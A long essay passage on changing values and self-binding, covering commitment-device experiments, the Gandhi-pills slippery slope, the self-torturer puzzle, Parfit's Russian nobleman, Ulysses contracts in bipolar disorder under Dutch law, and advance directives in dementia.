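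An experimenter can do better by adding something whose value to people won't change between the two choices, such as money paid much later. Suppose each person says, both in advance and on the day, how much of this later money she would give up to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. If she is consistent, her advance figure should equal the average of what she would say on the day. Suppose she offers $1 in advance, but on the day she would offer $5 one time in five and would otherwise pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead. Counting payments for the unhealthy snack as negative, her average on the day is only 20 cents. Learning on the day how hungry she is can't explain the gap, provided that hunger doesn't change what the later money is worth to her.

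Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019) used a similar method, asking people how much work they would do for various amounts paid later. If β is 0.7, a person who would ask $7 for a task when deciding in advance will ask $10 when she has to do it at once. Even this method can't show that somebody's ultimate values have changed, since she might have underestimated how unpleasant the work would be.

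In most studies, people revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately gratifying. Strack and Taubinsky doubt that this is a coincidence, so they don't dismiss the older experiments.

### Paying for a lock

A saver who puts her money out of reach seems to give better evidence that she expects to change her mind. If she expected only to learn more, she would want to keep her options open.

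In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They offered 710 of these clients, chosen at random, an account that clients couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, and 202 of the 710 clients (28.4 per cent) opened it. After a year, average savings in the whole group offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

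The survey included hypothetical choices between sooner and later payments. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, as expected if they foresaw their own reversals. But most people turned the account down, and their reasons are hard to infer. They may have had no trouble saving, feared needing the money in an emergency, or been sure they would start saving next month.

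Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher contract with about 2,000 Filipino smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. If they failed, their money went to charity. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract signed it, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer did not affect those who refused it, it raised the pass rate among those who signed by about 27 points. The difference between the groups remained in surprise tests after a year.

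A commitment can also do harm if it is too weak. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports an experiment with about 900 people on low incomes in the Philippines. John offered some of them an account in which they promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. About a quarter accepted. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty.

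This might happen to the saver with β = 0.7. When each deposit is due, it costs her $16 more than it is worth to her, so only a penalty above $16 will make her save. If she knows she is biased but thinks her β is 0.8, she expects the difference to be only $4 and decides that a $5 penalty will be enough. When the month comes, she pays the $5 and still doesn't save. She does worse than a naive saver, who never opens an account, and worse than someone who knows her β exactly and either chooses a large enough penalty or doesn't open an account. John's results fit this. People whose survey answers suggested that they were present-biased and knew it were less likely to open the account, and less likely to default if they did.

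Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues (*Who Chooses Commitment?*, 2022) tested more directly whether people who choose commitments understand their own self-control problems. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that made a payment conditional on going often enough. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But the researchers also offered contracts that paid only if people went less often, and about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. So many people are unlikely to have needed protection against both too little exercise and too much. Some of them probably misunderstood the offer, chose carelessly or wanted to please the researchers.

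Whether people accepted a contract also had little to do with how present-biased they were, or thought they were. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Strack and Taubinsky similarly conclude from this study that people who need commitment may refuse it because they want flexibility, and people who don't need it may accept it by mistake. They also cite a more encouraging finding by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that people who wanted commitment more tended to be more present-biased.

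Carrera and her colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left gym members worse off on balance. They calculated that paying members for each visit could have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently, without relying on members to predict their own behaviour.

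## Many small changes of value: Gandhi and the pills

A saver with present bias disagrees with her later selves only about which of them should go without. Other people's values change with each step they take, which makes the next step easier to accept. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Somebody offers him $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. They then offer him $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anybody, and giving the money to charity might save some lives, so he accepts, and they make him the same offer again.

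Perhaps the original Gandhi thinks he can safely go down to 95 per cent of his old reluctance, so he plans to take five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent, and he is comfortable going down to 90. If every Gandhi accepts a further drop of five points, Gandhi ends up killing everyone in sight. This suggests that he should refuse the first pill, but Alexander finds that odd too, since the first pill is almost a free million dollars.

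### How far he slides

We can put numbers on the story, purely as an illustration. There are 100 pills, and each pays $1 million. We measure the harm by the donations to charity that would make up for it, and we assume that the pills don't affect how much Gandhi cares about charity. By his original values, the harm after k pills, in millions of dollars, is

H(k) = 150 × (k/100)² = 0.015k².

The first pill does only $15,000 of harm, but the hundredth does nearly $3 million. Each pill also takes one percentage point off the weight he gives to harm. A Gandhi who has taken j pills therefore values stopping at k pills at

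V(k) = k − (1 − j/100) × 0.015k².

If someone offered the original Gandhi all 100 pills at once, he would refuse, because $100 million doesn't make up for $150 million of harm. If he could take them one at a time, he would prefer to stop at 33. The 33rd pill does $975,000 of harm, but the 34th does $1,005,000, which is more than the $1 million he would get for taking it. Stopping at 33 would leave him $16.7 million better off, with $33 million received and $16.3 million of harm done.

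A naive Gandhi starts taking pills with that plan, but the plan changes as he carries it out.

| Pills already taken | Weight he gives to harm | Where he would now most like to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 33 |
| 33 | 0.67 | 50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 67 |
| 67 | 0.33 | 100 |

Gandhi never reaches a pill that he wants to refuse. The 51st pill looks worse to him when he has to decide on it than any other pill does at its turn, yet he puts its harm at only about $757,500. So he takes all 100 and ends up $50 million worse off by his original values than if he had never started. By then he gives no weight to harm, so he thinks he has done very well.

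### Where foresight stops him

A sophisticated Gandhi works backwards from the last pill. After 99 pills he will hardly care about harm, so he will certainly take the hundredth. We can then look for the last Gandhi who would rather stop than go all the way. If he has taken k pills and expects to take all the rest once he takes another, he stops if

k − (1 − k/100) × 0.015k² > 100 − (1 − k/100) × 150.

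Moving the money to one side and the harm to the other, and then dividing by 100 − k, gives

0.00015 × (100² − k²) > 1, so k² < 3,333 and k < 57.7.

He therefore stops at 57 but not at 58.

| Pills already taken | Value to him of stopping now | Value to him of taking all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | $36.0 million | $35.5 million |
| 58 | $36.8 million | $37.0 million |

After 57 pills, Gandhi would like to take about 20 more and then stop. But he knows that after one more pill he would rather go on to the end than stop, so he stops at 57. The earlier Gandhis can foresee this, and each would rather go on to 57 than stop where he is. Even the original Gandhi prefers 57 pills to none, since they leave him $8.3 million better off (57 − 48.7). So he starts, knowing that he will take 24 more pills than he would like.

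By looking ahead, Gandhi avoids the worst outcome, but he gives up half of what he could have gained. This works only because, after taking 57 pills, he is still frightened of where the sequence would end.

### A limit at 33

Gandhi would get the full $16.7 million if someone could force him to stop at 33. A sophisticated Gandhi should therefore be willing to pay up to $8.4 million for an enforced limit. A naive Gandhi would gain far more from it but, like the naive social media user, he won't pay for it.

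Alexander suggests that Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. In our model, the Gandhi who has taken 33 pills values stopping there at $22.1 million and going on to 57 at $24.3 million. To stop him, the threatened loss has to be worth more to him than the difference, about $2.3 million.

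The friend also has to ignore any new instructions. Alexander points out that the Gandhi who reaches the limit will want to set a new one further down. In our model, he would ask the friend to move it from 33 to 50, then from 50 to 67, and finally to drop it altogether. If the friend agrees each time, Gandhi ends up where he would have been without a limit.

The number 33 is not special. A limit of 34 would cost Gandhi only $5,000 by his original values, and any limit from 26 to 41 would cost him less than $1 million. He has a very good reason to stop somewhere in this range, but hardly any reason to prefer one number in it to the next. He might sensibly choose 30, which costs him $165,000, if he or his friend would find a round number easier to defend. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, meaning an arbitrary point that takes on special value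 as a dividing line.

Alexander thinks a limit like this can sometimes hold without a friend to enforce it. He describes playing a computer game the night before work. At midnight he always wants ten more minutes, and at 12:10 he wants another ten. So he tells himself that the real choice is between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night, and this scares him into turning off the computer.

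The same thought would stop Gandhi at 33 pills if he believed it, because he would then value taking all 100 at slightly less than nothing. But if he can predict his own behavior well, he knows that he would stop at 57, and after 33 pills he prefers that to stopping at 33. Because he foresees this, he finds the threat of disaster less believable and can't use that threat to hold himself to the lower limit. He would have to be resolute or find someone to enforce the limit.

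Alexander also compares a limit to an alliance. He imagines a country where 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion and the rest are split evenly among 51 small religions. If the other religions do nothing while the atheists ban them one by one, the atheists will soon have the votes to ban them all, so the religions should agree to defend one another. Gandhi's selves have less reason to form such an alliance, because a Gandhi who has taken 33 pills gets more of what he now wants by breaking the agreement, whereas each religion survives because the others keep it.

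### If he misjudges the pills

Gandhi stops at 57 only because he knows how fast his values are changing. If the pills worked at a different speed and he knew it, he would stop somewhere else.

| Percentage points each pill takes off the weight he gives to harm | Where a sophisticated Gandhi stops | Gain by his original values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | $15.5 million |
| 1 | 57 | $8.3 million |
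| 1.25 | 42 | $15.5 million |
| 2 | 22 | $14.7 million |

With the weakest pills, he still cares enough about harm after taking 42 to refuse the next one, even when he considers that pill alone. With the two strongest kinds, he would soon reach a point where he would rather take all the remaining pills than stop. He knows this, so he stops sooner, and he does better by his original values than he would with the one-point pills.

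He does much worse if the pills are stronger than he thinks. Suppose each pill takes off 1.25 points, but he believes it takes off 1 and plans to stop at 57 pills. If he discovers his mistake by the 42nd pill, he will stop there. If he takes the 43rd, he will prefer going on to the end over stopping, whatever he predicts about his later selves, so discovering the mistake after that won't help. He then loses $50 million instead of gaining $8.3 million, though he underestimated each pill's effect by only a fifth.

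Overestimating how fast the pills change his values is safer. If each pill takes off 1 point, but after 42 pills he still believes that one more would send him all the way down, he stops and gains $15.5 million. By his original values, that is nearly twice what he would gain by predicting correctly.

An enforced limit at 33 gives the same result at every speed, because Gandhi chose it by his original values. But he needs to know the speed to set a large enough penalty. A penalty of $3 million is enough if each pill takes off 1 point. If each takes off 2, the Gandhi who reaches the limit gains more than $21 million by going on, so he will pay the $3 million. The Filipino savers who chose penalties too small to make them save may have made the same kind of mistake.

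### The self-torturer, who never changes

Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man who receives $10,000 each time he turns up the electric current applied to him by one setting. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in agony. Small steps can take him as far from where he started as they take Gandhi, without any change in his values.

By then the self-torturer would gladly give back the money to return to setting 0, whereas Gandhi has no regrets after the hundredth pill. On any given day, Gandhi can also rank all his possible stopping points. The self-torturer's preferences are circular, so wherever he stops, he would prefer another setting.

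This makes it hard to say what he has done wrong. In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) disagrees with the usual description of the puzzle, in which a series of rational choices leaves him with something that serves his preferences worse than what he had at the start. She thinks this is misleading because he has no ranking of the settings, so we can't say that setting 1,000 ranks far below setting 0. She discusses the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who concluded that someone who really had such preferences should go all the way to the top, because at every setting he would be worse off staying than moving up.

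Andreou rejects that conclusion. We compare options in pairs, but we also judge each one on its own as good, acceptable or terrible. The self-torturer can judge setting 1,000 to be terrible and a low setting to be fine, and it would be irrational to end up with something terrible when he could have had something fine. So he can have good reason to stop even though he prefers the next setting up. White (2017) similarly advises him to turn the dial at least a few times and stop before the pain gets too bad.

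He can't rely on foresight to decide where to stop. Suppose he gets no more offers once he refuses one, and he prefers the lower of two settings whenever they are at least 150 apart. He would stop at 850, because going on would take him to 1,000. Knowing this, he would stop at 700 to avoid ending up at 850, and the same reasoning leads down to 550, 400, 250 and 100. So he goes from 0 to 100 and stops with $1 million, which seems sensible. But if the dial had 50 more settings, the same reasoning would keep him at 0 with no money. He would do better to choose a limit from among the settings he could live with.

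A locked dial or a large enough penalty would help the self-torturer, just as such measures would help Gandhi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Robert Nozick's idea of symbolic utility, which is the value an action gets from what it stands for. After ten settings, the self-torturer might come to see the next one as standing for all the rest, and the thought of agony would then put him off. This could work for Gandhi too, but only while murder still repels him, which it might not after 90 pills.

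Bratman's argument from regret applies to the self-torturer but not to Gandhi. Tenenbaum and Raffman's advice to stop at any acceptable point also suits only the self-torturer, because it depends on having the same goal throughout. The self-torturer always wants to avoid extreme pain, but each pill makes Gandhi care less about not killing.

Andreou has also applied the puzzle to pollution. According to the encyclopedia, a community that values both its health and its luxuries can ruin its environment even if its members all want the same things, because one more month of indulgence never makes a noticeable difference. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) uses the self-torturer to make a similar point about aviation taxes. A small increase in Britain might put some people out of work and do almost nothing for the climate, but it would be a mistake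 to judge every such policy in isolation. People may also get used to dirty air and stop minding it. They would then have Gandhi's problem as well, and couldn't count on regret to make them change course.

### The police recruit

Alexander thinks that real slippery slopes are like Gandhi's when each change to a rule also changes people's opinions about what the rule should be. Something similar can happen to one person in a new job, such as Pettigrew's independent-minded police recruit, who expects to become more like his colleagues. Each month on the job, he may find it a little easier to do what everyone else does, without ever being offered a change in his values, as Gandhi is with each pill.

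The evidence that recruits change in this way is weaker than one might expect. Pettigrew cites *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014) on how and when such changes happen. In that study, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues questioned trainees from an English police force in the second week of training and again nine months later, and 39 trainees answered both times. They also compared the trainees with 912 people of similar ages in the general population.

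In their second week, the trainees already valued conformity and power more than other people did, and self-direction less. Nine months later, none of these values had changed by a statistically significant amount, and the trainees as a group were no further from the general population than before. The researchers concluded that people whose values suit police work tend to choose it, and found no evidence that training changed the trainees' values to fit the job.

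A sample of 39 could easily miss a small change, and nine months is a short time in which to detect a slow one, especially when the training lasts two years. We also can't infer much from the averages about Pettigrew's recruit, who is unusual because his values don't suit the job when he joins. Bardi and colleagues suggest that an officer like him might keep his old values by pursuing them in his spare time or finding a more independent role, such as designing programmes for trainees. They found clearer signs of adaptation among Poles who had moved to Britain, perhaps because migration had changed much more of their lives.

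Crimbrary's *From Crime Fighting to Public Protection* (2018) describes a longer study in which researchers interviewed new recruits four times over their first four years and found significant changes in their attitudes and beliefs. But attitudes may be easier to change than values. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *8.2 Socialization of Police* goes further, claiming that military-style training replaces recruits' personal values with those of the organisation. That claim doesn't fit the English trainees, though academies may differ.

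So the recruit can't know how fast he will change, or whether he will change at all, and he has no pills to count. "I'll leave if I become too conformist" would be a poor limit to set himself, because his idea of what is too conformist may change too. He would do better to choose something he will still recognise after his values have changed. For example, he could decide to resign if he ever lies to protect a colleague, or promise a friend that they will review his career together after three years.

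Even then, someone would have to hold him to it. He may one day lie for a colleague, sincerely believing that loyalty required it, and his friend will then have to decide whether the values he had as a recruit still deserve protection.

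## Binding a later self who will sincerely disagree

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a nobleman's wife who faces much the same choice as the recruit's friend. Her husband, a young Russian in the nineteenth century, will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to.

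*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) quotes the young man's explanation to his wife: "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to regard the man who remains as his "corrupted later self". When he inherits the land in middle age, he is no longer a socialist, and he asks her to revoke the document. Hedden's nobleman, with his two donations, is a variation on this story.

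### Why this isn't temptation

Unlike the social media user and Ulysses, the nobleman probably won't get his old values back. If his wife gives him the land, he may enjoy it for thirty years without regret, so Bratman's argument from regret gives her no reason to refuse.

She can't assume that he is confused either. He may have spent years studying farming and now think that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders, or he may just like being rich. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) calls people "answerable" for a change of values if they can still understand what they used to value and why, so that it makes sense to ask them for their reasons. This includes people who let their ideals fade while they were busy with other things, so the nobleman is answerable whether he argued himself out of socialism or drifted out of it.

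Binding him therefore raises a question about autonomy that the social media app hardly raises. Pettigrew points out that many philosophers think you reduce people's autonomy when you remove options they would have chosen. The app does this to the 1:05 self. We can reply that autonomy belongs to the person as a whole, and that the user endorses the app for nearly all of her life. The nobleman's wife can't defend the deed this way, because he endorses it for one part of his life and rejects it for another.

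### Each self for itself

One simple rule is that people should act on whatever values they have at the time. Franklin-Hall, following Parfit, explains why this seems natural to someone whose fundamental values have changed. She must think that she now sees her reasons more clearly, so her old values have no more weight for her than beliefs she has given up. The same goes for values she expects to have. She should try to adopt her later judgment now if she thinks it will be better, and disregard it if she thinks it will be worse.

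The young nobleman thinks his judgment will get worse, so this rule permits him to bind his later self. It equally permits the older man to hire a lawyer to undo the arrangement. If the young man foresees this, he has reason to hire a better lawyer first. The two selves could spend a good part of the estate on this contest, an outcome neither would want.

The rule also doesn't help the wife, who is neither the earlier self nor the later one. She could act on her own present values, but she would still have to work out how much a promise to her husband should matter to her.

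### Keeping faith with the earlier self

Parfit thought she was right to refuse. In his view, a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, makes someone the same person over time. If these connections weaken enough, he thought it made sense to speak of a new self in a stronger sense than the one used so far. Only the person you made a promise to can release you from it. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, who in this sense no longer exists, so nobody can release her. Her position is much like that of someone who made a promise to a friend who has since died.

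Beck accepts these assumptions about promises for the sake of argument and shows that they create a problem for Parfit. If the two selves are distinct enough that the older man can't release the wife, they are also distinct enough that the young man had no right to give away the older man's land, because nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The young man could give away only the land he would inherit while still a socialist, and in that case he would never ask for it back.

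The wife has also aged twenty years. If that has made her a new self, she isn't bound by her earlier self's promise. If the years have only weakened each spouse's connections to their earlier self, she is still partly bound, but her husband is also still partly entitled to release her. He has kept many of his memories and projects, and she made the promise to him as a whole person, not only as a socialist. Beck adds that if losing one's ideals is like dying, the marriage has ended too, and she is the nobleman's widow rather than the wife whose consent the document requires.

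Someone could defend the wife without Parfit's theory of selves by saying that her husband asked for the promise in case he later changed his mind, so he can't cancel it whenever it no longer suits him, as he could an ordinary promise. But his reason for asking doesn't explain why he should have been able to give up that right for life. The peasants may have a better argument, because if they knew of the deed and made plans around it, they have a claim that he can't waive on their behalf.

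### Letting the later self revise

The older man has to live with the result. It's easy for a young man to give away comforts he won't miss for twenty years. The older man has usually seen more of life too, although Franklin-Hall doesn't think this explains his authority. If it did, we could overrule competent adults in favour of their earlier selves whenever their judgment had got worse.

Franklin-Hall gives a different reason. A person makes up her mind over time, and her later conclusions are meant to replace her earlier ones. If we weigh the two against each other, we treat neither as a judgment about what is worthwhile. He considers the objection that the young nobleman in effect rejected the older man's values in advance, just as the older man now rejects his. He thinks we should still side with the later judgment, because otherwise we would ignore what the person did in changing her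 mind.

This is persuasive about the nobleman's own life. If he had once planned to become a monk and now wants to marry, what he thinks now should settle the matter. But Franklin-Hall limits his argument to what is good for the person whose values have changed. The peasants have a large interest in the estate, so showing that the older man is the authority on his own good doesn't show that he should get the estate back.

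### Counting every year alike

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the force of a reason doesn't depend on when a person has it. Someone who will have a reason to want something next year has a reason to provide for it now. In the nobleman's case, this suggests that his wife shouldn't favour one self over the other just because it comes earlier or later.

She could then try to add up his preferences. Suppose he is a socialist from 20 to 40 and a conservative from 40 until he dies at 75, and cares equally strongly about the land throughout. The conservative wins by 35 years to 20. If he died at 55 instead, the socialist would win by 20 years to 15. But it would be odd if the peasants' prospects improved because the landlord was expected to die sooner.

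Franklin-Hall gives the example of a woman who wanted for most of her life to be kept alive in all circumstances, changed her mind last year and is now permanently unconscious. If we go by how many years she held each wish, we have to follow the one she gave up. He also cites the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who decides to ride a rollercoaster on his fiftieth birthday. At fifty he doesn't want to, and his old wish gives him no obvious reason to do it.

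Nagel's view is more plausible if reasons don't simply come from preferences. There might be a right answer about what to do with the land, the same now as when the nobleman was 25. If so, the wife should ask which of his selves is right, and how long he held each view matters only as evidence of that.

### A nobleman with worse ideals

Imagine another young nobleman, who thinks that peasants exist to be worked. He fears that age will soften him, so he signs a document that will pass his estates to a cousin notorious for evicting tenants, and he has his wife promise never to consent to revoking it. By middle age he is ashamed of all this and begs her to consent.

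| Whose values decide | The socialist's deed | The harsh man's deed |
|---|---|---|
| Each self's, whenever it acts | each self may fight for his side | each self may fight for his side |
| The earlier self's | stands | stands |
| The later self's | falls | falls |
| Every year's equally | depends on how long he held each view | depends on how long he held each view |

Most people would want the first deed enforced but not the second. None of these rules gives that result, because each depends only on when the nobleman held his values, not on what they were. Pettigrew suggests that a person may give less weight to selves whose values are far from his present ones. This has the same weakness, since it would let the harsh young man discount the decent man he will become.

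We could say that a promise to help with something cruel doesn't bind anybody. That releases the second wife, but only because we have decided that the evictions would be cruel. Both wives have to judge their husbands' ideals, or at least what will happen to the peasants. If the first wife can't tell whether the peasants would do better with the land, she might reasonably let either her promise or her husband's greater experience decide. I don't think either should carry much weight beyond that.

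### Asking for treatment you will refuse

Some people with severe mental illness make an arrangement similar to the nobleman's by signing a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, which asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. In bipolar disorder, severe mania or depression usually passes, and people often lose the capacity to decide about treatment during an episode and regain it as they recover. Someone with the disorder who signs a directive can therefore expect her present values to return, and she may be grateful that clinicians acted on them.

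In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to apply "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 90 (10 per cent) said definitely or probably no, and nearly all the others were neutral.

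Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons that 565 people gave in their own words. Many gave more than one.

| Reason or concern mentioned | In favour (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can still be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
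| Problems with writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Loss of rights, respect or autonomy | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter had already given staff permission to detain her if necessary and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Others said they wanted to die whenever they were depressed and were very glad afterwards that they hadn't. An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another said that mania made her happy and productive, and feared that a psychiatrist would press her to sign away those periods along with the depressions.

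These figures probably overstate the support. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed a questionnaire, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well enough to fill in a form, so the survey mainly records the opinions of the selves who would do the binding. But of the 565, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had been detained, so many also had experience of what they might be binding themselves to. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services.

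Respondents commonly worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the directive. That would put them in the nobleman's position. A clinician who finds a two-year-old directive can't tell from the document whether the patient is refusing the drug because she is ill or because she thought it over while well and decided against it.

Researchers also disagree about when a directive should take effect. If clinicians wait until the patient has lost the capacity to decide, they may act too late to prevent much harm. If they act earlier, they may overrule someone who can still think. Researchers have proposed several rules, including one that ignores capacity altogether. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once capacity was gone, and that the loss would be obvious. Only twelve worried about how to confirm it. Gergel and colleagues take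 this as evidence that the danger of acting too early has been exaggerated. The responses do show that most of these patients remember a clear change in their thinking, but a clinician would have to recognise that change from the outside, while it was happening.

### The law in the Netherlands

Van Melle and colleagues (2023) report that Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, with updated rules since 2020. Patients could already carry a crisis card describing the care they wanted, but they could withdraw from it at any time. The drafters of the original bill explained in a memorandum, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that the card therefore gave clinicians no legal ground for overriding a patient's resistance.

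According to a memorandum from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2006), self-binding would allow clinicians to intervene before a patient met the legal test of dangerousness. It was also expected to influence patients outside the clinic, because they would know that breaking their agreements brought them closer to the point where they had asked clinicians to step in.

Under the current Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act, a person must be at least 16 to make a self-binding declaration and must draw it up with the clinician responsible for her care, as a leaflet from the provider GGZ Oost Brabant (2024) explains. She states which kinds of compulsory care she accepts, and an independent expert must confirm that she understands the declaration and its consequences. Arkin's *Wvggz*, a guide from another provider, recommends a declaration especially for people whose condition varies and who have been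 treated before, since they can foresee what they will need.

Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* gives the general conditions for compulsory care, which must be effective, proportionate and the only way to prevent serious harm. A judge must authorise it, or the mayor in a crisis. *Autonomy and Compulsory Care in the Netherlands* adds that in the ordinary procedure the public prosecutor petitions the judge, and an independent psychiatrist is brought in beforehand. Dutch law thus divides the role that the nobleman gave his wife alone among several people who, unlike her, have no estate to gain.

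The Dutch patients and professionals interviewed for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* thought that directives could increase autonomy and make treatment more timely, but they also saw practical problems. It can be hard to decide when to activate a directive, it might be unavailable in a crisis, and patients are disappointed when professionals don't follow it. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of the researchers work, reports that the researchers recommend storing directives in a secure digital system and having a neutral person present when they are drafted.

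The act may change. In May 2025, two state secretaries asked the leadership of the Supreme Court for advice on a draft revision, according to Hoge Raad's *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*. The draft would add a formal definition of the self-binding declaration, according to the explanatory notes on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site. Officiële bekendmakingen's *A4 Verwarde personen* (2026) calls for a different and simpler law on compulsory treatment.

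### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

The Dutch act doesn't cover dementia, which falls under a separate law. Dementia also poses a different problem, because the patient usually won't recover and look back on what others did for her.

Suppose a translator signs a directive refusing antibiotics if dementia leaves her unable to read. Years later she catches pneumonia. By then she can't read and has forgotten the directive, but she enjoys the garden and her visitors.

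In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, in feeling pleasure and avoiding discomfort, from critical interests, in the things that we believe make a life genuinely better, such as achievements, relationships and living up to our ideals. Dworkin thought that critical interests depend partly on a person's own convictions, since value "cannot be poured into a life from the outside". He concluded that when dementia leaves someone with no view of her life as a whole, we should go by the view she used to have. Franklin-Hall thinks Dworkin also assumed that critical interests always matter more than experiential ones. On that assumption, the translator's directive outweighs her pleasure in the garden.

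The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser held that a patient's interests depend on the capacities she has now. She wrote that privacy and dignity may be essential to the well-being of most competent people, but that it is "nonsense" to claim they affect many patients with severe mental impairments. Dresser also observed that people who make plans for dementia may be wrong about what it will be like. The translator may have imagined a life without books would be miserable, but she has found it quite pleasant.

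Some philosophers go further and say that someone with severe dementia has become a different person, who shouldn't have to live or die by a stranger's values. Parfit used a similar idea to argue that the nobleman's wife should keep her promise to his earlier self. In the dementia case, the idea is a reason not to follow the earlier self's wishes, and Beck said the same should have been true in the nobleman's case.

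It seems harsh to let a contented woman die for the sake of a conviction that she can no longer understand. But Dresser's view also has an implication that is hard to believe. It implies that if someone destroyed the manuscript of the translator's last book, he would have done nothing against her interests, merely because she had forgotten writing it.

### Interests that outlast the values behind them

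The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between these two. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can't assess their lives as a whole but still value particular things, and that their present values should then take priority. She later argued that caring, which demands less than valuing, is enough. The translator cares about her visitors, so on this view her present outlook determines what is good for her.

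Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin and Jaworska both give all the authority to one self at a time. In his example, Ms Bell always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family, but now she has advanced dementia and delights in giving them to her neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she still cares about some things but not about keeping the heirlooms, and that at 88 she can no longer care about anything in Jaworska's sense. On Jaworska's view, keeping the heirlooms in the family isn't in her interest at 85 but is again at 88. That is strange, and it would be stranger still to foresee this when she is 85 and let her give them all away.

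He proposes to consider each value separately. If Ms Bell still understands why the heirlooms mattered to her and no longer thinks they do, she has revised her view and her family should accept it. If dementia has taken away that understanding, she isn't answerable for the change. As the philosopher Dennis McKerlie puts it, she "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Her old value then remains her last real judgment and gives her what Franklin-Hall calls an enduring interest. But her delight in giving matters too, because what she cares about now can also give her interests.

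Franklin-Hall contrasts such patients with Don, a contented husband and father who once meant to stay a bachelor. Don says he can't understand his old self, but he could easily explain what was attractive about having no family to look after. Franklin-Hall admits that the difference is one of degree, so there will be hard cases.

Not every old value survives in this way. A man who loved city life only for how it made him feel loses nothing by forgetting it once the city stops having that effect. When an enduring interest conflicts with what a patient wants now, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was just before the illness, watching her present life with sympathy and knowing that she is about to live it, and then asking what she would want. The translator might see how much her later self enjoys the garden and tear up the directive, or she might still want it followed.

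This test leaves the final decision to the earlier self, but only after she has seen what she would be deciding about. Franklin-Hall replies that only the unimpaired person can consider both points of view. He doesn't claim the test settles what doctors should do. He focuses on everyday cases because life-and-death decisions raise further questions, and he accepts that honouring an old value may do a patient more harm than good.

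The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins would reject enduring interests altogether. She argues that something can benefit a person directly only if she responds well to it at the time, or would if she knew about it. Franklin-Hall answers with a dying man who has longed for his daughter's forgiveness. When she leaves a message forgiving him, he feels so wretched that it only annoys him. If we think she has still given him something he wanted, we are judging by his settled outlook, not his mood. This is a good argument against Hawkins's version of the rule, but it is less decisive about dementia, because the dying man still has his settled outlook, whereas Ms Bell may have permanently lost hers.

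### Changing the nobleman's story

The nobleman's wife would have an easier decision if he became a conservative only during episodes of mania and was a socialist again within weeks. She should then refuse to revoke the deed until he recovered, as he would expect her to, because this would protect the man he would soon be again.

Now suppose that dementia destroyed his socialist convictions, and that he asked for the land, unable to understand why he had once wanted to give it away. His request would no longer express a considered change of view. Giving the peasants the land would also do him little harm if he still had a warm house and people he liked around him. Holding him to an earlier vow to live in a hut would be much harder to justify, because he would be cold every night for an ideal that meant nothing to him.

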